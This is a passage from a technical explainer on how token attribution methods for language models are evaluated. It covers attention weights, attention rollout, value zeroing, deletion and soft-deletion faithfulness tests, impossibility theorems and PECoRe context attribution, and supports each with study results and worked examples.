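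The length still doesn't account for direction. If the target logit rises with the first component and falls at the same rate with the second, A raises it by 0.09 and B lowers it by 0.10. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, which accounts for direction by multiplying each value vector by a rescaled form of its attention weight and by the gradient of the logit. It then keeps only the positive results.

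Another problem is that positions stop corresponding to single words after the first layer. By the last layer, the vector at "because" may hold information about "manager" that earlier layers moved there. A large weight on "because" could then mean the head is retrieving information about the manager. Inseq uses the final layer by default, after this mixing has happened.

Some early tokens also receive large attention weights regardless of their content. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) found these attention sinks while measuring how attention fades with distance. Between 5 and 95 tokens back, the average weight fell by 91% in GPT-2 and by 87% in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. At exactly 100 tokens back, it jumped to about 9 times its value at 95 in GPT-2 and 29 times in Llama, because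 the sampled position was the start of the text.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention as an explanation concerned older models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and the model used the result to classify the text or answer a question.

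Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent network had already combined information from many words before it reached the attention layer.

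Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave nearly the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if such different heat maps fit the same prediction, neither can show why the model made it. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. When a patient's record contained a few decisive words, moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

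Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, overriding a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

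"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests. One set all attention weights equal, which barely affected news classification: the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. A task that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything. Another test retrained models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary without deliberate manipulation. They varied a lot for negative diabetes cases.

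For the other two tests, they trained an adversarial model to copy the original's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb it reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its weights were very different. They then gave both models' weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
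|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, and the adversarial ones were much worse on every task except anaemia. Trained weights therefore carry information about which words matter for a task. This is a weaker claim than that they show what caused a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the adversarial models should concern anyone looking for one faithful explanation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why someone who wants faithful scores for input words would choose attention over methods designed to produce them.

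### Tests on decoder-only models

Huang and Chan tested Inseq's last-layer attention on Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Their deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first and tracks how often the model's answer flips, and the insertion test adds tokens back in the same order. In the other two tests, they keep or remove tokens at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and adjust every method so that it affects the same expected number of tokens.

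| Test | Attention | Input × gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Llama 8B (higher is better) | 0.276 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| Deletion, Mistral 7B (higher is better) | 0.302 | 0.260 | 0.238 |
| Insertion, Llama 8B (lower is better) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.213 |
| Insertion, Mistral 7B (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Keeping tokens, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
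| Removing tokens, Llama 70B (higher is better) | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.377 |

Attention did better than its reputation suggests. It had the best score of all methods for deletion on Mistral and for keeping tokens on the largest model. It was also the fastest, at 0.31 seconds per film review on Llama 8B compared with 0.63 for saliency.

But the results depended heavily on the task. In the insertion test on Llama 8B, where lower scores are better, attention did better than input × gradient on IMDb reviews (0.085 to 0.129) but much worse on yes-or-no questions about a passage (0.189 to 0.101). When the test removed tokens on the two smaller models, attention was about as good as random scores, averaging 0.77 and 0.51 compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores.

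Huang and Chan also repeated the tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that changing a token affected only the content the model read from it. Several gradient methods then did better than attention at choosing which tokens to keep, but by less than 0.02 on average. Huang and Chan concluded that some tokens with large weights have little effect on the output.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared a model's attention when it obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and when it failed. The paper reports that, where the pressure to use the word was strong, the average weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A heat map of these averages would look the same whether or not the model obeyed, but averaging could have hidden a difference confined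 to a few heads.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context during a breakdown. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it ranked third of the five in attention received. The comparison averaged attention across the heads of a late layer, much as Inseq does by default, but covered only 36 runs.

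Dangal and Shakya changed attention directly by adding a constant to the query-key scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. This raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24% but did not consistently improve predictions on any of the four models. In a separate experiment on OPT, replacing the prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. The tokens could therefore matter even if extra attention to them does not help. However, the increase in attention was small in absolute terms, from 0.011 to 0.013 on OPT, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only 5 tokens back, but measured many of the effects 40 to 90 tokens back.

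### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to solve the mixing problem by following attention through all the layers back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, A.
2. Replace A with ½A + ½I, where I is a table in which every position reads only from itself. This stands for the residual connection.
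3. Multiply the tables together, from the first layer to the last.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and in every layer the second position puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on itself. Step 2 turns these into 0.4 and 0.6. The first token's score is 0.4 after one layer, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 after two, and 0.998 after 12. In a text generator, the first position can't attend to later ones, so any score that reaches it stays there. In a deep model, rollout can therefore highlight the first token even without an attention sink.

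*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to text generators and tested it on finding relevant text in SQuAD passages, where rollout's average precision was 23.1. The paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7. On images, rollout produced large artifacts at the last two patches, perhaps because causal masking stops positions from attending to later ones.

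Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the share from other positions and found it considerably below one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of movement through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

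Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from each input token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that it is rarely used because it requires so much computation. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, the formula for its running time gives a value 120,000 times that of the first method.

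### Value zeroing and attention knockout

Value zeroing changes what a layer reads and measures the result. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed this procedure for scoring how much position i uses token j in a given layer:

1. Run the layer normally and save its output vector at position i.
2. Set the value vector of token j to zero in every head, leaving all queries and keys unchanged.
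3. Recompute the output at i, including the residual connection and the feed-forward part.
4. Use the cosine distance between the two outputs, which measures the difference in their directions, as the score.

In the two-token example, zeroing A's value removes a vector of length 0.09 from the head's output, while zeroing B's removes one of length 0.50. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights in that layer do too, whereas removing a word from the prompt would change them. Repeating the procedure for every pair of positions gives one table per layer, and Mohebbi and colleagues combine the tables with rollout when they need a single score per input token.

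They tested value zeroing on BERT and two similar models with sentences from BLiMP, the grammar collection that Yin and Neubig also used. In each sentence, they hid a word that had to agree with another word, the cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the cue "pictures" requires the hidden word to be "do" instead of "does". Raw attention gave the cues lower scores than random numbers did, while value zeroing identified them better than the other attention-based methods in every layer.

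The faithfulness test compared the scores with the fall in the correct word's probability when each input token was blanked out. The rank correlation for value zeroing was 0.26 on the original BERT and 0.31 on a version trained further for the task. For attention combined by rollout, it was −0.10 and −0.07 on the same two models. Value zeroing had the highest correlation of all the methods, but 0.31 is modest, and the evidence covers only grammatical agreement in models that don't generate text.

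Huang and Chan found no such clear advantage on text generators. Value zeroing was the best method for deletion on Llama 8B (0.286), but it was behind attention on Mistral. On Llama 70B, it was no better than random scores at choosing tokens to remove (0.378, compared with 0.377 for random scores). It also took 45 seconds per film review on Llama 8B, about 150 times as long as attention, because it repeats the computation for every token.

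Inseq lets users restrict the zeroing to particular heads and layers. Its release notes describe the effect as equivalent to attention knockout, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses to find the connections a model needs to recall a fact. Knockout stops one position from attending to another. Setting the weight to zero after softmax removes the same product of weight and value as value zeroing does. Blocking the connection before softmax also increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. In the example, blocking A before softmax would raise B's weight from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.5 to 5, while value zeroing would leave both unchanged.

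Both methods intervene on the model's internals, so they can show that a connection matters, which an attention weight alone can't. A small effect is harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues point out that information may already have passed between two positions in earlier layers, so blocking the connection in one layer doesn't remove that information. The cosine distance in value zeroing also measures a change in an internal vector, which may have little effect on the next token. To test whether "manager" influenced "he", one can block the connection across several layers and measure the change in the probability of "he".

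## Testing whether scores reflect the model's computation

Attribution scores can't be checked against known correct answers, the way a spam filter's decisions can be checked against emails that people have already labelled. Nobody knows how much each word mattered to a network with billions of weights. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, blame this lack of ground truth for the field's inconsistent definitions of "relevance". People can mark the words that ought to matter, but comparing scores with those marks only tests plausibility, which is how well the scores match human judgment.

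Researchers therefore use the scores to predict something they can measure, such as what the model does when the highest-scoring words are missing. Each test replaces the broad question of faithfulness with a narrower one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that these narrower questions are not equivalent, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Deleting and inserting words

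Suppose a model labels the review "a gripping, funny film" as positive with probability 0.90. Removing "gripping" lowers the probability by 0.45, removing "funny" lowers it by 0.15, removing "film" lowers it by 0.05, and removing "a" has no effect, regardless of which other words are missing. Method A ranks the words in that order. Method B ranks them "film", "gripping", "a", "funny". A deletion test removes the words one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability after each removal.

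| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.39 for A and 0.56 for B. A smaller area is better because the probability fell sooner. An insertion test starts with an empty review and adds the words back in the same order. Its areas are 0.76 for A and 0.59 for B, and a larger area is better.

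Studies differ in what they plot. Huang and Chan removed 5% of the tokens at a time and counted flipped answers, so a larger area under the curve is better in their deletion test. In the example, the answer flips after one removal for A and after two for B.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are simpler measures that use a fixed number of words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. With the top two words, A has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05, while B has 0.50 and 0.15. The two measures can disagree. If a review contains ten enthusiastic words and a method finds two of them, those two may be enough for a positive label, but removing them will barely lower the probability because eight remain.

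All these tests assume that the probability falls because the model lost information, not because the damaged text is out of distribution. Generated text adds another difficulty, since the model may not need the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) selects the source sentences that best explain an output, then prompts the model once with only those sentences and once without them. Removing the sentences had a limited effect for every method tested, because the model could still write plausible text from memory. The similarity measure also affected the results, as cosine similarity gave methods that match words directly an advantage from surface overlap.

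### Soft deletion and the ReAGent comparison

Soft-NC and Soft-NS are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores themselves, not only their order. For Soft-NC, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of losing its embedding, or each part of it, to a zero. For Soft-NS, it has an 80% chance of keeping it. The test then compares the model's next-token probabilities p with the new probabilities q, using the Hellinger distance:

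H = √(½ Σ (√p(w) − √q(w))²), with the sum running over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Zhao and Shan adopted it for text generation because the probability of one particular token often fell almost to zero whatever they removed, which made methods hard to tell apart. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

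Soft-NC = D(high scores removed) / D₀

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(high scores kept)) / D₀.

For example, if D₀ is 0.8 and the distance is 0.6 after removing the high-scoring tokens and 0.2 after keeping them, both measures equal 0.75. Higher values are better for both.

Zhao and Shan used these measures in 2024 to compare ReAGent, their method that uses replacement words from RoBERTa, with seven others on six GPT and OPT models. The models completed sentences containing a clue to the next word (LongRA), answered questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) and continued biographies (WikiBio). The table gives averages over the six models. Each result is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's score and the score for random attributions, so 0 means the method did no better than random.

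| Method | Soft-NC, LongRA | Soft-NC, TellMeWhy | Soft-NC, WikiBio | Soft-NS, LongRA | Soft-NS, TellMeWhy | Soft-NS, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
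| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

ReAGent came first in every column. Zhao and Shan also averaged the results by model. Across both sets of averages, ReAGent ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Soft-NS on the largest GPT model, where ReAGent scored 1.01 and the best method scored 1.15.

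ReAGent's lead depended heavily on its settings. Zhao and Shan report seven runs on LongRA with the smallest GPT-2 model, using different limits, replacement rates and numbers of repeats. ReAGent's Soft-NC score ranged from 1.48 to 4.01, and the main comparison uses 4.01. GradientSHAP scored 1.87 on the same task and model, higher than ReAGent in three of the seven runs.

### Holding the amount of text equal

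Soft-NC and Soft-NS have a more general flaw. Because a token's score sets its chance of staying in the text, a method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text, even if it ranks the tokens badly. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
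| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every established method on Soft-NS. They kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods did, so the model's output stayed closer to the original. The ReAGent comparison used the same measures without correcting for the amount of text kept, which may also explain some of the differences it found between methods.

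The corrected measures, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a target π. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, which average 0.45. The ranking stays the same, but the test now keeps 45% of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan adjust every method's scores to the same π, repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under the curve.

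When the amount of text was held equal, the ranking on film reviews nearly reversed. Random scores dropped to last place on π-Soft-NS, and attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two.

Grad-ELLM, the new method in the study, gives token i the following score in one layer:

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ g(c) λᵢ vᵢ(c)), with the sum running over the components c of the token's value vector vᵢ.

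Here g is the gradient of the target logit with respect to the layer's attention output, and λᵢ is the match between the query and token i's key, rescaled between 0 and 1. Ordinary attention weights often concentrate on a few tokens, and this rescaling spreads the scores over more tokens. In a review containing the phrase "very little positive", Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase, whereas other methods tended to highlight "positive" or a neighbouring word.

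Huang and Chan averaged the results over five datasets: two of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions, and the story and biography tasks from the ReAGent study. Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models, but its lead was small. It scored 0.92 on Llama 8B, compared with 0.89 for DeepLIFT, and on Mistral 7B both methods scored 0.52 to two decimal places. On Llama 70B, it was 0.004 ahead of attention. The lead on Llama 8B came entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Over the other four datasets, attention and value zeroing both averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55.

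No method dominated π-Soft-NS, and on the two smaller models Grad-ELLM beat only ReAGent and random scores. Random scores sometimes did well under the corrected measures. On short film reviews, they had the best π-Soft-NC on one of these models and came second to Grad-ELLM on the other. Huang and Chan found that methods generally beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the model needed that much context or the methods had ranked the most important tokens in the wrong order.

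ReAGent did much worse here than in Zhao and Shan's study. On π-Soft-NC, it scored 0.76 and 0.50 on the two smaller models, compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. However, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds to save computation, while Zhao and Shan's runs had needed 108 to 364 rounds on average. Huang and Chan also ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommend. For Grad-ELLM, by contrast, they tried up to five layer settings and chose the best for each dataset and model, based on the same measures they then used to compare the methods.

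People who propose a new attribution method often also design the test on which it scores best. They can do this in good faith, because the same idea of what makes a token important can shape both the method and the test. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM is better suited to measures that use the whole distribution of scores than to ones that depend on a few top-ranked tokens. In their insertion tests, it did worse than every method except ReAGent and random scores. A comparison would be stronger evidence if the researchers running it had no method of their own among those tested and tuned all the methods equally.

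### Planted shortcuts and randomized weights

Another approach is to create a case where the right answer is known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2022) does this for text classifiers. The researcher adds an artificial word to some training examples so that it determines the label, then trains a classifier. After checking that the classifier follows the artificial word, the researcher counts how often an attribution method ranks that word first. If it does so in 80 of 100 texts, its precision is 0.80.

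This test doesn't depend on interpreting a change in probability after deletion, but it requires a specially trained model. A single word that decides the answer is also easy to find, so a method that finds it may still fail when a model combines weak evidence from many words.

LongRA offers a similar test for text generators without planting anything. In one prompt, the speaker flies to Japan, digresses about a dream of a grandmother, and ends with "I was staying in the capital". The model should continue with "Tokyo". Zhao and Shan kept only prompts for which the model made the same prediction with and without the digression, so a good explanation should include the clue, "Japan", and leave out the digression. They tested attribution methods on the smallest GPT-2 model. Each method selected as many words as a separate search had needed to reproduce the prediction.

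| Method | Selections with the clue | Selections without the digression |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, all layers | 94% | 71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Attention, last layer | 90% | 75% |
| Input × gradient | 47% | 47% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

ReAGent did well but didn't come first in either column, and attention averaged over all layers did just as well. Yet on the same task and model, attention's Soft-NC was worse than random (−0.23) and ReAGent's was the highest (4.01). At least one of these tests must be a poor guide to which method found the words the model used. LongRA has a clearer correct answer, although an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the digression had no influence. A method can also avoid the digression by highlighting irrelevant words elsewhere, which may explain attention rollout's 93%.

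Developers can also build a small model by hand whose construction determines the correct scores. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks for the Interpreto library, for both classification and generation. These checks can catch errors in the code but can't show that a correctly programmed method works on a large trained model.

Randomization tests can detect attribution methods whose scores don't depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image model's weights with random ones and compared the heat maps before and after. A faithful map should change, because the randomized model has lost what it learned. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards, fails this check. Pham and colleagues applied the same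 idea to text in their tests of input marginalization.

Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's scores are right. A method that always highlighted the word to the left of the most important one would pass, because its scores would change along with the model.

### Impossibility theorems

Some limits on attribution are mathematical and apply whatever test is used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, provided that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.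 Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

A case with one input shows the problem. Take two models with a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But a slight increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of g, and you can't tell from the score alone which will happen. With many inputs, a sufficiently flexible class of models still contains pairs that give a feature the same score but behave differently near the input.

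The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. A plain gradient distinguishes the two models, with a slope of 1 for f and −2 for g, but it can miss an effect that appears only over a larger distance. The theorem also does not show that integrated gradients fails on a particular language model, since a trained model may behave more regularly than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, not generated text.

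The paper also gives the main counterpoint to its own theorem: a test tied to a specific task can still succeed. Once the user has a precise question, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether the model would still suggest golf if Dave were a doctor, the user can change the word and run the prompt again. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid drawing general conclusions from a score, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour is unknowable.

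Two related results concern inputs that tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated, but proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups. This gives some theoretical support for Captum's option to treat "Palm Coast, FL" as one unit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two clues always appear together in the training data, one model may come to rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second, so a faithful ranking must differ between the two models. This matters more to people who want to generalize across retrained models than to someone explaining one fixed model.

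Evidence from inside a model also suggests that the direction of an effect is harder to recover than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features. It compared each feature's attribution scores with the effects of changing that feature directly. The size of the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 to 0.28, but the signs of the scores did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effects. Because the study tested internal features rather than prompt tokens, these figures may not apply to heat maps of text.

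### Circular tests and training on masked text

Deletion tests are partly circular when the method under test also works by deletion. A test that removes the top word and measures the fall in probability will always rank feature ablation first or equal first, because ablation scores each word by that same fall. This would be true even if the probability fell only because deleting a word left the model with unnatural text. The advantage is weaker when the test removes several words, since ablation removes one at a time and can miss words that provide the same information.

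Huang and Chan make the same point about value zeroing, which they expect to be the best possible method in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. They suggest that counting flipped answers, as their own tests did, may weaken this advantage. Some evaluations are also circular because they test completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to be complete pass such tests trivially.

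A deletion test would be more informative if the model had learned what a missing word means. Hase and colleagues retrained small classifiers on altered texts for this reason. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to a language model trained from scratch. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of a change to the input, within a chosen tolerance.
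- Validity: the change produces an input of a kind that the model met during training.

Suppose the scores imply that masking "lawyer" will lower the logit of "golf" by 1.2, and running the model on the masked prompt lowers it by 1.0. The error is 0.2, so the agreement condition is met if the tolerance is 0.3. The validity condition is met if the model's training included masked prompts. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the agreement condition in standard models, because sensitivity to a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a word. Methods that substitute zeros or random tokens fail the validity condition.

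Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. It learns by restoring masked tokens, and the masked share varies from none of the text to all of it. This range suits deletion curves, which cover every level of deletion. Most GPT-style models are not trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

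Training a model on masked inputs makes the measured effect of masking more meaningful, but attribution scores can still fail to predict that effect. In the example where either Dave's job or his city is enough to predict golf, each clue has an ablation score of 0. Adding the scores wrongly predicts that masking both clues will have no effect.

Steerling-8B's token scores come from integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. The model saw only the two ends of the path between mask and token during training, because training either hides a token or shows it and never blends the two. Madsen and colleagues are therefore not strictly right to describe the path as consisting of states the model saw in training. Replacing the token outright would meet the validity condition more fully. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure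 how accurately the token scores predict the effect of masking.

The proposal helps people using an existing GPT-style model understand a weakness of deletion tests more than it helps them fix it, because retraining would change the model they want to explain.

### Disagreement between methods and the libraries' warnings

Different methods can score tokens very differently for the same prediction. In the LongRA test, with the same model and prompts, GradientSHAP included the clue in every selection, while attention rollout included it in only 36%. One prompt mentioned arriving in Tennessee and led the model to predict "Nashville". Integrated gradients gave "Tennessee" a high score but also highlighted the irrelevant digression. ReAGent mostly did not highlight the digression.

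Which method looks best also depends on the task. In Huang and Chan's deletion test on Llama 8B, where higher is better, value zeroing scored 0.262 on long film reviews and saliency scored 0.168, below the 0.177 for random scores. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, saliency did better, with 0.296 to value zeroing's 0.249. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on a different kind of prompt.

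Some disagreement between gradients and ablations is legitimate because they measure different things. Agreement can also mislead when methods share a weakness. Saliency and input × gradient start from the same gradient, and their average results in Huang and Chan's corrected tests were within 0.004 of each other on the two smaller models. If that gradient is uninformative, a second map based on it adds little. Agreement between a gradient method and the effect of editing the actual prompt is more convincing.

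It also helps to test a method on the model and task at hand and compare its scores with random ones. Poché and colleagues list faithfulness metrics for Captum and for Interpreto, which offers insertion and deletion, but none for Inseq. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that Inseq makes it easy to compare methods but has no explicit way to evaluate the faithfulness or plausibility of their scores.

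A heat map with a good faithfulness score may not be useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that, for image models, faithfulness metrics were poor predictors of how useful explanations were to people. In the only two tasks where attribution helped, the least useful methods were among the field's best-scoring methods on a faithfulness metric. One suggested reason is that a heat map can show that the model used an animal's ear without showing whether the ear's pointed shape mattered.

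Sarti and colleagues advise users to check Inseq's results case by case and not to use its explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings. Their reasons are that attribution methods offer no clear guarantee of identifying a specific model behaviour and that users may read their own biases into the results. A bank would go against this advice if it showed a loan applicant a heat map as the reason for a refusal.

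## Finding the context passages behind an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer with those passages as context. A reader who doubts a sentence in the answer will want to know which passage it came from.

The simplest approach is to ask the model for citations, but models often leave them out. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, prompted two 7-billion-parameter models to cite their documents. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation, and Llama 2 left 62.4%. The citations that models do give are also generated text, and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) summarizes a study of one 8-billion-parameter model by van Dort and Heuss,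 who found that shallow heuristics drove the citations and that the model produced them in parallel with the answer. Attribution methods instead look for the passages that affected the model's output.

### PECoRe and the attribute-context command

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, introduced PECoRe, which has two steps:

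1. Find the context-sensitive tokens. The model writes an answer with the context present. The program then removes the context, forces the model to write the same answer, and compares the next-token probabilities of the two runs at every position.
2. Score the context. For each context-sensitive token, the program looks up what the model would have written there without the context. It uses that token as the foil in a contrastive attribution, which gives every context token a score.

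The usual measure in the first step is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the probability of token w with the context and q(w) its probability without it, then

KL = Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If the context raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other tokens share the rest in the same proportions as before, the divergence is 0.51.

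Inseq runs PECoRe through its `attribute-context` command. In the example from Inseq's release notes, the context is "George was sick yesterday." and the prompt that follows is "His colleagues asked him to come". GPT-2 continues with "to the hospital. He said he was fine".

| Step | Measure | Threshold | Token selected | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find context-sensitive output | KL divergence | 0.428 | hospital | 0.548 |
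| Score the context | Saliency, with a difference in probability as the target | 0.460 | sick | 0.516 |

In Inseq's source code, each threshold defaults to one standard deviation above the mean score. Users can change the number of standard deviations or cap the number of tokens selected.

Such a threshold depends only on how the scores compare with one another, so the command would still select "hospital" if every divergence in the answer were a hundred times smaller and the context hardly mattered. It therefore helps to check the scores as well as the highlighted words. The default L2 norm removes signs, so the score of 0.516 measures how sensitive the choice of "hospital" over its foil was to the word "sick", not whether "sick" favoured "hospital".

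### Agreement with human annotation

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English-to-French translation, where the right translation of a word often depends on an earlier sentence. "It" becomes *il* or *elle* depending on the gender of an earlier noun, and "bow" becomes *arc* for a weapon but *ruban* on a gift. The test used 250 passages of subtitle dialogue and 400 handwritten examples. People had marked the words that depended on context and the earlier words they depended on, and the researchers measured how well PECoRe's selections matched these marks.

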